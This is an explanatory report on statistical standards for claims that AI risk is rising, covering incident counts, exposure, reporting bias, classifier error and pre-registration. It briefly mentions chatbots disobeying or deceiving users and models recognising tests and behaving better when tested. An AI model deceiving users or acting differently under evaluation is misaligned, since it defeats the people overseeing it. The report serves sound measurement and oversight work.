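# Statistical reporting standards for public claims that AI risk is rising

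## What AI monitoring bodies measure, and what a claim of rising risk says

AI risk monitoring is the repeated measurement of harm, misbehaviour or dangerous ability in artificial intelligence systems. Government institutes, an intergovernmental organisation, think tanks and crowd-sourced databases carry it out and publish the results. Each tracks an indicator, which is a quantity measured repeatedly by a stated rule and taken as a sign of risk. Newspapers and ministers usually receive a trend claim, which is a statement that the indicator, or the risk behind it, has risen, fallen or changed pace. Statistical reporting standards are rules for how a publisher making such a claim defines a figure, what it adjusts for and what it may conclude. National statistics offices have long worked under such rules. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues,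 2026) found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes a typical trend claim that documented AI incidents "continued to rise". The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024.

The 55% increase in recorded incidents would measure growth in danger only if the database caught the same share of incidents in both years and people used AI no more in 2025 than in 2024. AI use grew over that period, and the Stanford report states that the infrastructure for responsible AI is "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". The headline figure is correct as a count, but what it implies about risk is still open.

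### Who publishes the figures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, tests models itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first released in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. Staff set each model tasks such as finding a flaw in computer code or writing a laboratory protocol, normally running each one ten times, and plot the results by date. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks, for instance, went from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy as one use of these trends.

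The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses news reports to track AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor (AIM) draws on a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models then sort the AI-related stories. A story counts as an "incident" if an AI system led to actual harm, and as a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The hazard category is broad, and in early December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included in it a speech by the head of MI6 and a cryptocurrency exchange's new security fund. The OECD labels the tool a beta version and asks readers not to report its contents as the official views of the organisation or its members.

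The AI Incident Database also relies mainly on journalism, but human editors decide what goes in. It is a private, crowd-sourced project that began in 2020, and it supplies evidence to others, including Stanford's index.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with public money from the AI Security Institute. The Observatory collects posts in which users describe AI systems disobeying or deceiving them, and it identified nearly 700 cases in its first large study. The OECD's monitor then recorded news coverage of that study as an event, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

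For the purposes of public standards, a monitoring body is a public or publicly funded organisation that measures AI risk repeatedly and publishes the results. The Institute, the OECD and the Observatory meet that definition. The AI Incident Database and Stanford's index do not, though much public argument relies on their numbers.

### Event counts and test results

AI monitoring bodies publish two kinds of series. Event counts total the real-world events that somebody noticed, and test results are scores on tasks that the tester chose.

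A tester fixes the number of attempts and sees every outcome, so wider use of AI or more press attention cannot raise the score. But a model harms nobody by completing a hacking exercise. The score measures what the model can do under set conditions, and a claim about harm needs separate evidence. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its evaluations do not capture every factor behind real-world impact. Many of its charts also plot the best performance so far, which can rise or stay level but cannot fall.

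Event counts cover real harm, or at least reports of it, but the people who compile them have almost no control over how events happen or become known.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI incidents are rising" can mean any of these:

1. The recorded number of events rose.
2. The true number of events rose.
3. The risk per use rose.
4. The rise sped up.

A single equation links the first three. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count mixes together how much people use AI, how often use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Written out:

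**expected recorded events = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks run. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded in the data. The product of these three is the expected count, and actual counts vary around it by chance.

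Recorded AI harms can increase while the risk per task falls, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people run 10 million AI tasks in a year, 2 in every 100,000 end in harm, and one harm in ten reaches a database. The database should record about 20 of the 200 harms. The next year, use doubles, better safeguards cut the harm rate to 1.5 in 100,000, and journalists report more of the harms, so 15% reach the database. It should now record about 45 of that year's 300 harms. The recorded number has more than doubled and the true number has grown by half, but the risk per task has fallen by a quarter.

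The same arithmetic applies to the Stanford headline. The recorded count grew by a factor of 1.55, which is the product of growth in exposure, the harm rate and reporting probability. Assuming reporting held steady, the harm rate rose by 29% if use grew by 20%, but fell by 22% if use doubled. The database does not measure use, so the count alone cannot show whether the harm rate rose or fell.

The number of recorded incidents is mostly easy to establish, but it depends on how editors search for them. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. In the roundup for the last batch, Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo had prompted a search back through the local press. At least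 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and another describes an arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Without the Kosovo entries, the batch would still be about a fifth larger than the previous one, but the previous batch also came partly from similar searches in Balkan media, as the AI Incident Database (2026) noted at the time.

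A single record can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Counting harms instead of entries puts the 2025 figure between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few entries were composite accounts covering many people. The equation holds only if the person counting has defined what one event is.

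Estimating the true number of incidents from the recorded number requires some knowledge of the probability that an incident is reported. That probability is certainly well below one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches incidents to company disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported cases and over-represent large English-speaking companies. A low reporting probability would not distort the trend if it were constant, but it changes over time. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Atherton told TIME magazine the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Stanford HAI's survey of business leaders helps here because it does not rely on press coverage. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to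 50%. This is some evidence of a real increase, though a narrower one than the headline rise in incidents, and it depends on firms noticing their own failures.

Calculating risk per use requires a measure of how much people use AI, and the OECD's data show how easily a substitute can mislead. Stanford HAI reads AIM as evidence of a "consistent and sharp increase", with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD's monitor page says that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the same system, describes that share as stable. These statements can all be true for the dates and definitions they use, but none gives the risk per use. Dividing by the volume of AI news corrects for how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the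 media* (2026) more safely describes its patterns as patterns of "proportional media coverage".

Saying that the rise sped up requires comparing growth in at least two periods, and the answer can depend on whether growth is measured in incidents or as a percentage. Booth gives growth in the AI Incident Database as 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, there were about 78 more incidents in 2024 than in 2023. There were 129 more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 55%. The number of incidents added each year therefore grew a great deal, while the percentage growth barely changed. A claim that the rise sped up has to state which measure it uses.

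### Confounders, breaks, change-points and intervals

A confounder is something other than risk that changes over time and moves the indicator. Public attention is the obvious one for incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, explains that people report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, and because AI use is growing in the same years, use and incidents appear linked. But as AI becomes routine, each mishap is less newsworthy and fewer get reported. The paper suggests that this underreporting is probably much the larger effect, which is hard to reconcile with Atherton's remark about scrutiny. If so, the count understates the growth in harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It uses Google search interest as a measure of attention and tries to separate spikes in publicity from changes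 in risk.

A series break is a point after which figures are not comparable with earlier ones because the definition, source or method changed. AIM has one in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques for identifying incidents. The OECD says it is re-annotating the older entries by the new method. Until that work is complete, any difference between the October and December 2024 figures will partly reflect the change in method.

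A change-point is a date when the level or slope of a series appears to have shifted. The AI Incident Database listed fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and the annual count has climbed steeply since, so an analyst would probably place a change-point around then. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought far more users and press coverage, so the date alone does not show which part of the equation changed.

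A confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate that allows for chance. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals it produced would contain the true value. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. The interval is also wide, so the data fit a roughly threefold advantage in odds about as well as a sevenfold one.

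A confidence interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. If we treat the 233 and 362 incidents as independent random events, the 95% interval for the growth factor runs from about 1.3 to 1.8. Chance alone would rarely produce that much growth. But the calculation assumes a fixed reporting probability and leaves out exposure, so it supports only a claim about the number of recorded incidents.

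### What a wrong claim leads to

Mengesha and colleagues base the recommended response on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. They call a situation "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is not falling, and recommend urgent investigation and possibly regulation. A situation is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling; safeguards seem to be working, and officials should keep watching. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but harm per exposure is rising, which calls for targeted protection. It is "receding" if neither is rising, and may need nothing further. Cases with too little evidence stay unclassified.

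In the invented example above, the recorded count rose from 20 to 45 while the harm rate fell. An agency that relied on the count alone would declare that risk was rising. It might then restrict a product that was getting safer, or order changes to safeguards that were working, and its audience would probably be more sceptical of its next warning.

A real rise in risk can also be missed for ordinary reasons. If the harm rate doubles while editors lose interest and report half the share of cases they used to, the count stays flat. If users abandon a dangerous product, the count may even fall while the remaining users face greater risk. Officials then leave failing safeguards in place, and the people exposed get no warning.

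How much either mistake matters depends on the decision. A fraud helpline planning its staffing needs the true number of victims, because more victims require more staff whether the scams became more effective or only more common. A regulator asking whether a chatbot has become less safe needs the harm rate, because a rise in victims caused entirely by a rise in users would not mean the chatbot had become less safe.

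## Fixing the indicator, the counting rule and the analysis in advance

Measuring either the true number of harms or the harm rate requires choices about how to count, and small choices can turn a flat series into a rising one. Staff who make those choices after seeing the figures may unknowingly favour the more newsworthy version. An indicator is registered if the monitoring body published its definition and planned analysis, with a date stamp, before anyone had seen the data. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds a duty for researchers to follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departure from it.

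### What a registration contains

An invented registration, for a count of frauds that use a cloned voice, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event definition | A person or firm sends money after hearing a voice that AI had cloned |
| Unit | One victim, however many articles or payments |
| Sources | A named fraud-reporting service and 40 listed news outlets |
| Search terms | The full list, in every language searched |
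| Duplicates | Reports with the same victim and date count once; a later lawsuit joins the original record |
| Classifier | Exact model version, prompt and settings; a person reads every report it flags |
| Denominator | Adults who received a phone request for money, from a yearly survey |
| Comparison period | January–June 2028 against January–June 2027, each counted 60 days after it closes |
| Analysis | Ratio of the two rates, with a 95% interval |
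| Change to announce | A rise, if the whole interval lies above 1.1 |

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template question that settles several of these items: how many risk events occur per period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm? For their count of harmful chatbot conversations, the opportunity is a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An analyst who fills in the opportunity has named the denominator and cannot later change it unnoticed.

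The comparison period needs more than two dates, because databases change after the fact. Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that merging duplicate names can alter totals "without any new external incident occurring", and they advise researchers to record the date of any export. In the invented registration, each period is counted the same length of time after it ends, because editors have otherwise had longer to find old incidents than recent ones.

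Mengesha and colleagues call a trend flat when it moves by less than 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, or about 5%. Choosing the threshold in advance matters more than its exact value, because otherwise an organization can announce a 4% rise one year and dismiss a 4% fall the next.

### Two rules for what counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The two best-known public sources define the term differently. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

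The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors check each submission for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal contribution from that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

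The two rules classify some ordinary cases differently. The database column below follows Atherton and McGregor's guidance. The OECD column follows the OECD's published definitions, though its classifier might label some cases differently in practice.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A bank employee stops a transfer that a cloned voice had prompted | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard |
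| Researchers show that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | "Issue", outside the incident count | Hazard, if harm is plausible |
| A firm's AI project exposes staff data through ordinary access controls | Out of scope | Possibly an incident, since developing AI led indirectly to a rights violation |
| A victim sues months after the harm | New report on the existing incident | Probably a second event |

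The lawsuit would probably count twice because the OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. A surge in court cases about old harms could therefore raise the OECD's count without changing the database's.

A registration that specifies only a count of "AI incidents" fixes very little. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, urged a US government workshop to "be specific about your incident types". A complete classification is unlikely to arrive soon. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unsolved whether categories can cover every incident exactly once without becoming too coarse to be informative. A monitoring body can register one narrow type of event in the meantime.

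Definitions also change within a single source. The second version of the database's guide, dated 1 October 2026, allows separate entries for a deception campaign and one of its component events when both are useful. Atherton and McGregor list this among rules that are new or clarified. If editors previously made one entry for such a campaign, counts after that date will be higher for the same events.

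Removing duplicates can matter more than any of this. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for their self-harm question, a language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories about chatbots' general tendencies, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The original counts look like a nearly tenfold rise, but the remaining cases are too few to support any growth rate. The OECD does use a language model to group repeats, comparing each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, but many evidently got through.

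### How classifier errors produce a trend

Some incident counts rely on automated classifiers, which can make more mistakes as they screen more reports. Suppose 200 true incidents occur in a year, with one report each. A classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other reports. If it screens 100,000 reports, it finds 160 true incidents and wrongly flags about 100 other reports, so the published count is about 260. The next year, journalists write more about AI, and the classifier screens 170,000 reports. It again finds 160 of 200 true incidents but wrongly flags about 170 other reports. The published count rises 27%, to about 330, even though the number of true incidents hasn't changed.

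In the first year this classifier classified 99.86% of reports correctly. That figure measures accuracy on individual reports, not the error in the total, which statisticians call misclassification bias. TeBlunthuis (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed communication research that used such classifiers and found that scholars largely ignored this bias.

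An analyst who knows both error rates can undo the bias:

**true incidents = (flagged reports − reports screened × false-flag rate) ÷ (share found − false-flag rate)**

This gives (260 − 100) ÷ 0.799, or about 200, for the first year and (330 − 170) ÷ 0.799, also about 200, for the second.

Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, compared this correction with a popular alternative. The alternative uses a hand-checked sample to estimate what share of flagged reports are true incidents and what share of unflagged reports are missed ones, then applies those shares to the new totals. This method is more accurate when the sample comes from the same period as the data, but the shares go out of date when the proportion of true incidents among the screened reports changes. In the example above, applying first-year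 shares to second-year totals gives about 271 incidents, an apparent rise of 36%, which is worse than making no correction. Meertens and colleagues show that a larger first-year sample would not remove this bias.

The formula assumes that the error rates stay the same from one period to the next, which is doubtful if the classifier handles a new kind of AI failure badly. It also needs a very precise false-flag rate. Checking 10,000 irrelevant reports by hand would turn up about ten wrong flags, and a result of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. On 170,000 reports, the corrected count could lie between about 20 and about 310.

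It is simpler for a small monitoring body to have people read every flagged report, which means 260 readings in the first year and 330 in the second. This leaves 160 true incidents in each year. The 40 true incidents that the classifier misses make the level too low but do not distort the growth rate, as long as the classifier keeps missing the same share.

The OECD's monitor screens about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Its methodology gives two figures for how many of these are recorded as incidents or hazards, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Wrongly flagging 1% of the screened events would add about ten a day to the count. To reduce such errors, a small language model discards unrelated events, a larger one checks the rest, and the classification of individual articles can override the label on the whole event. The methodology gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell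 how much of the count is mistaken.

### Testing a classifier on ten incidents

Classifiers also sort incidents that humans have already accepted. The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker in which a language model classifies each entry in the AI Incident Database by harm, cause and severity. The World Disasters Report and TIME magazine have used its output. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how reliable these labels are.

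The team picked ten incidents, one from each of seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately and classified each incident under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, risk area and a finer subdivision of risk area. They discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label. The team gave eight language models the same instructions and compared their answers with the consensus. It also ran each model three times on the same incident to see whether the answer changed.

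The human reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, cause and risk area. They did much worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the mistakes and draft five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every scheme. It also gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

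These results justify little beyond a larger study. With only ten incidents, a model that matched the reviewers on eight could have a true match rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The team also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test the models, so the final score may partly reflect a fit to those incidents. The comparison also slightly favors the models, because the human baseline measures agreement between two people working alone, each making mistakes, while the models are scored against a label that had some of those mistakes removed through discussion. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans to enlarge the sample and hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

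Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on their own classifier, with two monitoring questions. The classifier's answers fell within the spread of the human panel's, but Mengesha and colleagues regard the test as only a sanity check because it had so few data points.

Published trend claims already depend on labels of this kind. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportion of incidents at the "unacceptable" EU risk level has risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. If the database held 362 incidents for that year, 4% would be about 14 incidents. A few wrong labels could create or erase such a trend, and in the pilot, models were weakest at assigning the EU risk level. The claim should be held until the team completes its planned full reclassification.

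### Changing the classifier

Replacing a classifier creates a series break unless someone measures the difference between the old and new versions. Statistics offices measure it by running both versions on the same records. The UK's Office for National Statistics updated the software that assigns causes of death in January 2020. Before the update, it used the new version to recode 42,413 deaths from 2017 that had already been coded with the old one.

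More than 98% of the deaths stayed in the same broad group, but deaths from infections fell 19.8%, from 430 to 345, because the new coding rules attributed more sepsis deaths to the serious illness that preceded the sepsis. A reader who compared 2019 with 2020 without knowing this might have credited doctors with a large reduction in infection deaths. The ONS therefore published comparability ratios. The ratio for infections is 345 ÷ 430, or about 0.8, and multiplying an old count by it makes that count roughly comparable with a new one. The ONS repeated the exercise for its next software change, in January 2022.

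An AI monitoring body could copy most of this with some adjustments. The ONS warned that its sample was too small for uncommon causes of death, and serious AI incidents are far less common among news stories than infections are among deaths. A random sample of a few thousand stories might contain almost none. Staff would do better to run both classifiers on every story for several months and publish a ratio with an interval for each category.

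The old classifier must also still be available. Many monitoring bodies rent language models from companies, which may withdraw them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that a provider may also change a model's behavior without changing its name. The paper therefore asks researchers to register the exact version and the date of access. The OECD names its models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini) but does not give dated versions.

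The other option is to relabel the whole archive with the new classifier, as both the OECD and the MIT team have chosen to do. This gives a consistent series but changes figures that people have already quoted. The body should keep the old series public so that readers can see how much of any new trend comes from the relabelling.

### Why the analysis comes before the data

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a monitoring body tests 20 independent indicators and none has really changed, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. A press release about a false alarm would look the same as one about a real rise to readers who didn't know about the other 19 indicators.

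MIT's tracker divides incidents into 24 subdomains, and the OECD groups media reports into 14 themes. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 71% for MIT's tracker and 51% for the OECD's. The categories are not quite independent, because both bodies look at shares of a total, and one share can rise only if another falls. The figures are still a fair approximation.

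The usual remedy is the false-discovery correction that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed. The analyst ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 × rank ÷ 20, so the first threshold is 0.0025 and the second is 0.005. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, and announces that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

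Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04. Without a correction, the body would announce all five findings. With the correction, it would announce only the first three, because the last two exceed their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0125. For independent tests, this method keeps the expected share of false findings among those announced at or below 5%. If even one false alarm would do serious harm, the body could use a threshold of 0.0025 for every indicator, and would then announce only the first finding.

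The correction for multiple testing works only if the analyst counts every indicator that anyone tested, so the list has to be public before testing begins. The correction also accounts only for chance. If press attention raises five indicators together, all five may pass the corrected test even if risk has not risen. Retesting one series every month also raises the false-alarm rate and requires different methods.

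Choosing among analyses has the same effect as choosing among indicators. Vaccaro simulated an anchoring experiment with language models as the subjects. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule, the result ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher free to choose a combination after seeing the results could have reported either.

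### What happened when medicine tried registration

Clinical trials have the longest record with registration. The US registry opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, yet researchers still often depart from what they registered. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a check of 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015 and early 2016. The published reports left out 354 outcomes specified in the trials' registrations or protocols and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that, across 27 studies of the problem, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the main outcome.

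The urgency of the pandemic may have made outcome switching more common. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials (49%) had changed their main outcome between registration and report. Only 16 of the 104 trial reports gave a reason. Monitoring bodies face similar pressure after a frightening AI incident, when ministers want a figure within days.

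Even so, some evidence suggests that registration improves research. Vaccaro cites studies in which registered research reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered research, as expected if registration leaves less room to search for a striking result. Careful researchers may also be more likely to register, so registration may not explain the whole difference. The lesson from medicine is firmer. Outsiders could count the switched outcomes only because a public record existed, and nobody had stopped the switching. A monitoring body should therefore print its departures from the plan beside the headline figure and ask someone outside the team to compare the published analysis with the plan.

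### Proposals to register AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed registration for AI tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered those criteria, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public plan before anyone builds the test. Vaccaro's template includes the trial runs, so readers learn how many prompts a researcher tried before choosing one. All three deal with single studies. For a claim about a trend, the plan would also need to state the comparison period and how large a change must be to be announced.

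A fixed plan gives little protection if the analyst can try it in private first, and anyone can rerun a language model at will. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which predate public chatbots, so the correct share was zero. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day should have fewer half the time.

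Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, they looked for set-ups that gave a false result of at least three percentage points on one model, and checked whether the same result appeared on the next model. It did not in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They then registered the experiment itself in March 2026 and waited for a new model. Six of the seven set-ups that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the new model. Seven set-ups is a small sample, and in the larger test about a quarter of the false results recurred on the next model, so the method reduces the problem but does not remove it.

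If a monitoring body switched to the newest model for every release, its figures would no longer be comparable over time. It could still occasionally check a rise by labelling both the old and the new period with a model built after it wrote the labelling instructions. If the rise disappears, it probably came from the instructions.

*Reproducibility* (2025) supports registration for AI research used in governance but acknowledges that it can add stress and lengthen projects, and notes that AI research venues do not require it. Participants in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) struggled to turn a broad problem into an exact specification before they had worked with the data. This should be easier in monitoring, which repeats the same measurement, because a body can develop its method on last year's data, register it, and apply it to next year's.

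### Hazards that nobody registered

A registered list contains only the indicators its drafters thought of. Wei and Heim note that models may show unexpected abilities after release, which may lead to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. A list drawn up in 2021 would probably have had no entry for chatbots that encourage self-harm. If officials may cite only registered indicators, they will be late to report the hazards that matter most.

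A body can also have a second, exploratory tier, in which it may publish anything it notices as long as it labels the finding as unregistered. Vaccaro's template makes the same division by having researchers declare which analyses test a prior hypothesis and which only suggest new ones. A promising exploratory finding can become a registered indicator, which the body then tests on data collected afterwards.

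Labels are often lost when others repeat a claim, though. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post stating that "deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A note about status in the last paragraph would not have prevented that. A body has more control over its own title and numbers, so it can put "exploratory" in the title and leave out any growth percentage that a journalist could quote without the label.

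Waiting for new data also takes time, up to a year for an annual indicator. But a public warning does not always need a trend. One well-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a suicide is reason enough for one, and the body has to wait only before claiming that such cases are increasing. A more serious danger is that a body might put every claim in the exploratory tier, where the rules are lighter. Publishing the number of claims in each tier would at least make this visible.

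Scheduled reviews can keep the registered list of indicators up to date. If a body announces that it will add, drop and redefine indicators every January, it cannot easily redefine one in June because the May figure was awkward. AI can change a lot in a year, so the rules should allow urgent changes between reviews, provided that the body marks a series break and gives its reason. The COVID-19 trials suggest that many will omit the reason unless someone requires it.

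### Indicators that people can game

If a body publishes exactly what it will measure, everyone affected learns how to change the number. A developer can train a model on the published test questions until it behaves well on those and little better elsewhere. Companies can lower event counts by settling complaints quietly so that they never reach a newspaper, and campaigners can raise them by sending every case they find to a crowd-sourced database.

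A body can keep some test items secret. It registers the number of items, how it drew them and how it will score them, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them. When it later releases the items, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody swapped them. Registration services already let authors date-stamp a document and decide when to make it public.

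Secret items also make gaming measurable. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of both the published and the secret items one year, then on 5% of the published items and 18% of the secret ones the next. Most of the improvement is then specific to the published items, and the body should report the 18%.

This protection weakens with use because a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to see the secret questions as the tester asks them. The body must therefore keep writing new questions and showing that they are as hard as the old ones. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of questions they have not seen. Secrecy also does not prevent a model from recognising when it is being tested and behaving better.

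An event count has no equivalent of the secret question, because readers need the full definition to know what the number means. A monitoring body can hide its search terms until the period ends, but no search terms will find an incident that a company has kept out of the newspapers. A second source that the same people cannot easily influence, such as a survey of victims, helps more. If the media count falls while the survey shows no change, the body has reason to suspect the media count.

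## Separating more harm from more use and more reporting

Suppose people use an AI system 1 million times one year and 2 million times the next. Harms double from 1,000 to 2,000, and the share of harms that reach a public database rises from 10% to 12%. The database records 100 harms in the first year and 240 in the second.

| Figure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
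| Recorded harms | 100 | 240 | 2.4 | How many cases did the database's editors handle? |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 | How many people may need help? |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Has the system become more dangerous to use? |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | How complete is the database? |

A monitoring body usually sees only the recorded harms. If it also knows how much people used the system, it can divide the 2.4-fold growth in recorded harms by the 2-fold growth in use and publish a growth factor of 1.2. Readers would probably take that as a 20% rise in risk, but the whole increase comes from better reporting. The body also has to adjust for changes in reporting, which is harder than adjusting for use.

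### Adjusting for use

The usual tool is Poisson regression, which models counts of independent events whose average rate can change. The analyst fits this equation:

**log(expected reports) = log(exposure) + a + b × time**

Statisticians call log(exposure) an offset because the analyst adds it without estimating a coefficient. Moving it to the left-hand side gives the logarithm of reports per use, so b measures growth in reports per use. In the example, the growth factor e^b is 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 1.52. The interval includes 1, so counts of 100 and 240 are too small to show even that reports per use rose.

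Poisson regression also assumes that the variance of a count equals its average. AI incidents often arrive in clusters, so many analysts use negative binomial regression, which has the same equation but a larger variance:

**variance = average + α × average²**

If α is 0.05, a count that averages 100 has a variance of 600 instead of 100, and the interval for the growth factor widens to between 0.6 and 2.3. An analyst who ignored the clustering would announce many changes that were only random variation. Estimating α requires a long monthly series, because two yearly totals contain almost no information about it.

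The offset assumes that, at constant risk, twice the use brings twice the harm. That can fail if later users are less careful than early adopters, or if fraudsters run out of easy victims. The analyst could estimate a coefficient for log(exposure) instead of fixing it at 1. But if use grows by a steady percentage each month, log(exposure) rises in a straight line over time, and no regression can separate its effect from a linear time trend. Separating them requires data from places, products or months in which use grew at different rates.

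A bigger difficulty is that monitoring bodies rarely have a count of uses, so they substitute something easier to find. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) used the number of stars that developers had given to face-swapping software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Any error in the growth of such a proxy produces an error in the result. Suppose the body in the example counts user accounts, and use doubled. If accounts tripled, the 240 reports would look like a 20% fall in reports per account. If accounts grew by only 50%, because existing users did more, the same reports would look like a 60% rise. The interval from the regression doesn't include this error, so the body should publish the result under each plausible proxy and claim only what holds under all of them.

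### Correcting for late reports

Some harms become public months after they happen, so counts for the latest months are too low. To correct for this, analysts use older records to estimate what share of eventual reports arrive within a given time, then divide the current count by that share.

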